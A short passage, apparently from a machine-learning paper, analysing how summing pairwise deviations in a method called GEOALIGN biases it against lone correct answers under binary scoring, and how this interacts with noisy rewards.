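The sum also creates a bias when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If one of eight answers to a hard problem is correct, it forms a pair with each of the seven wrong answers, while each wrong answer belongs to only one pair. Even if every pair deviates equally from the average direction, the correct answer's total is seven times that of each wrong answer. If GEOALIGN removes the correct answer, only wrong answers remain and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that summing was more robust than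 averaging when rewards were noisy, perhaps because a lone correct answer is then more likely to be a scoring error. With a reliable checker, a lone correct answer may be the most useful response in the group.
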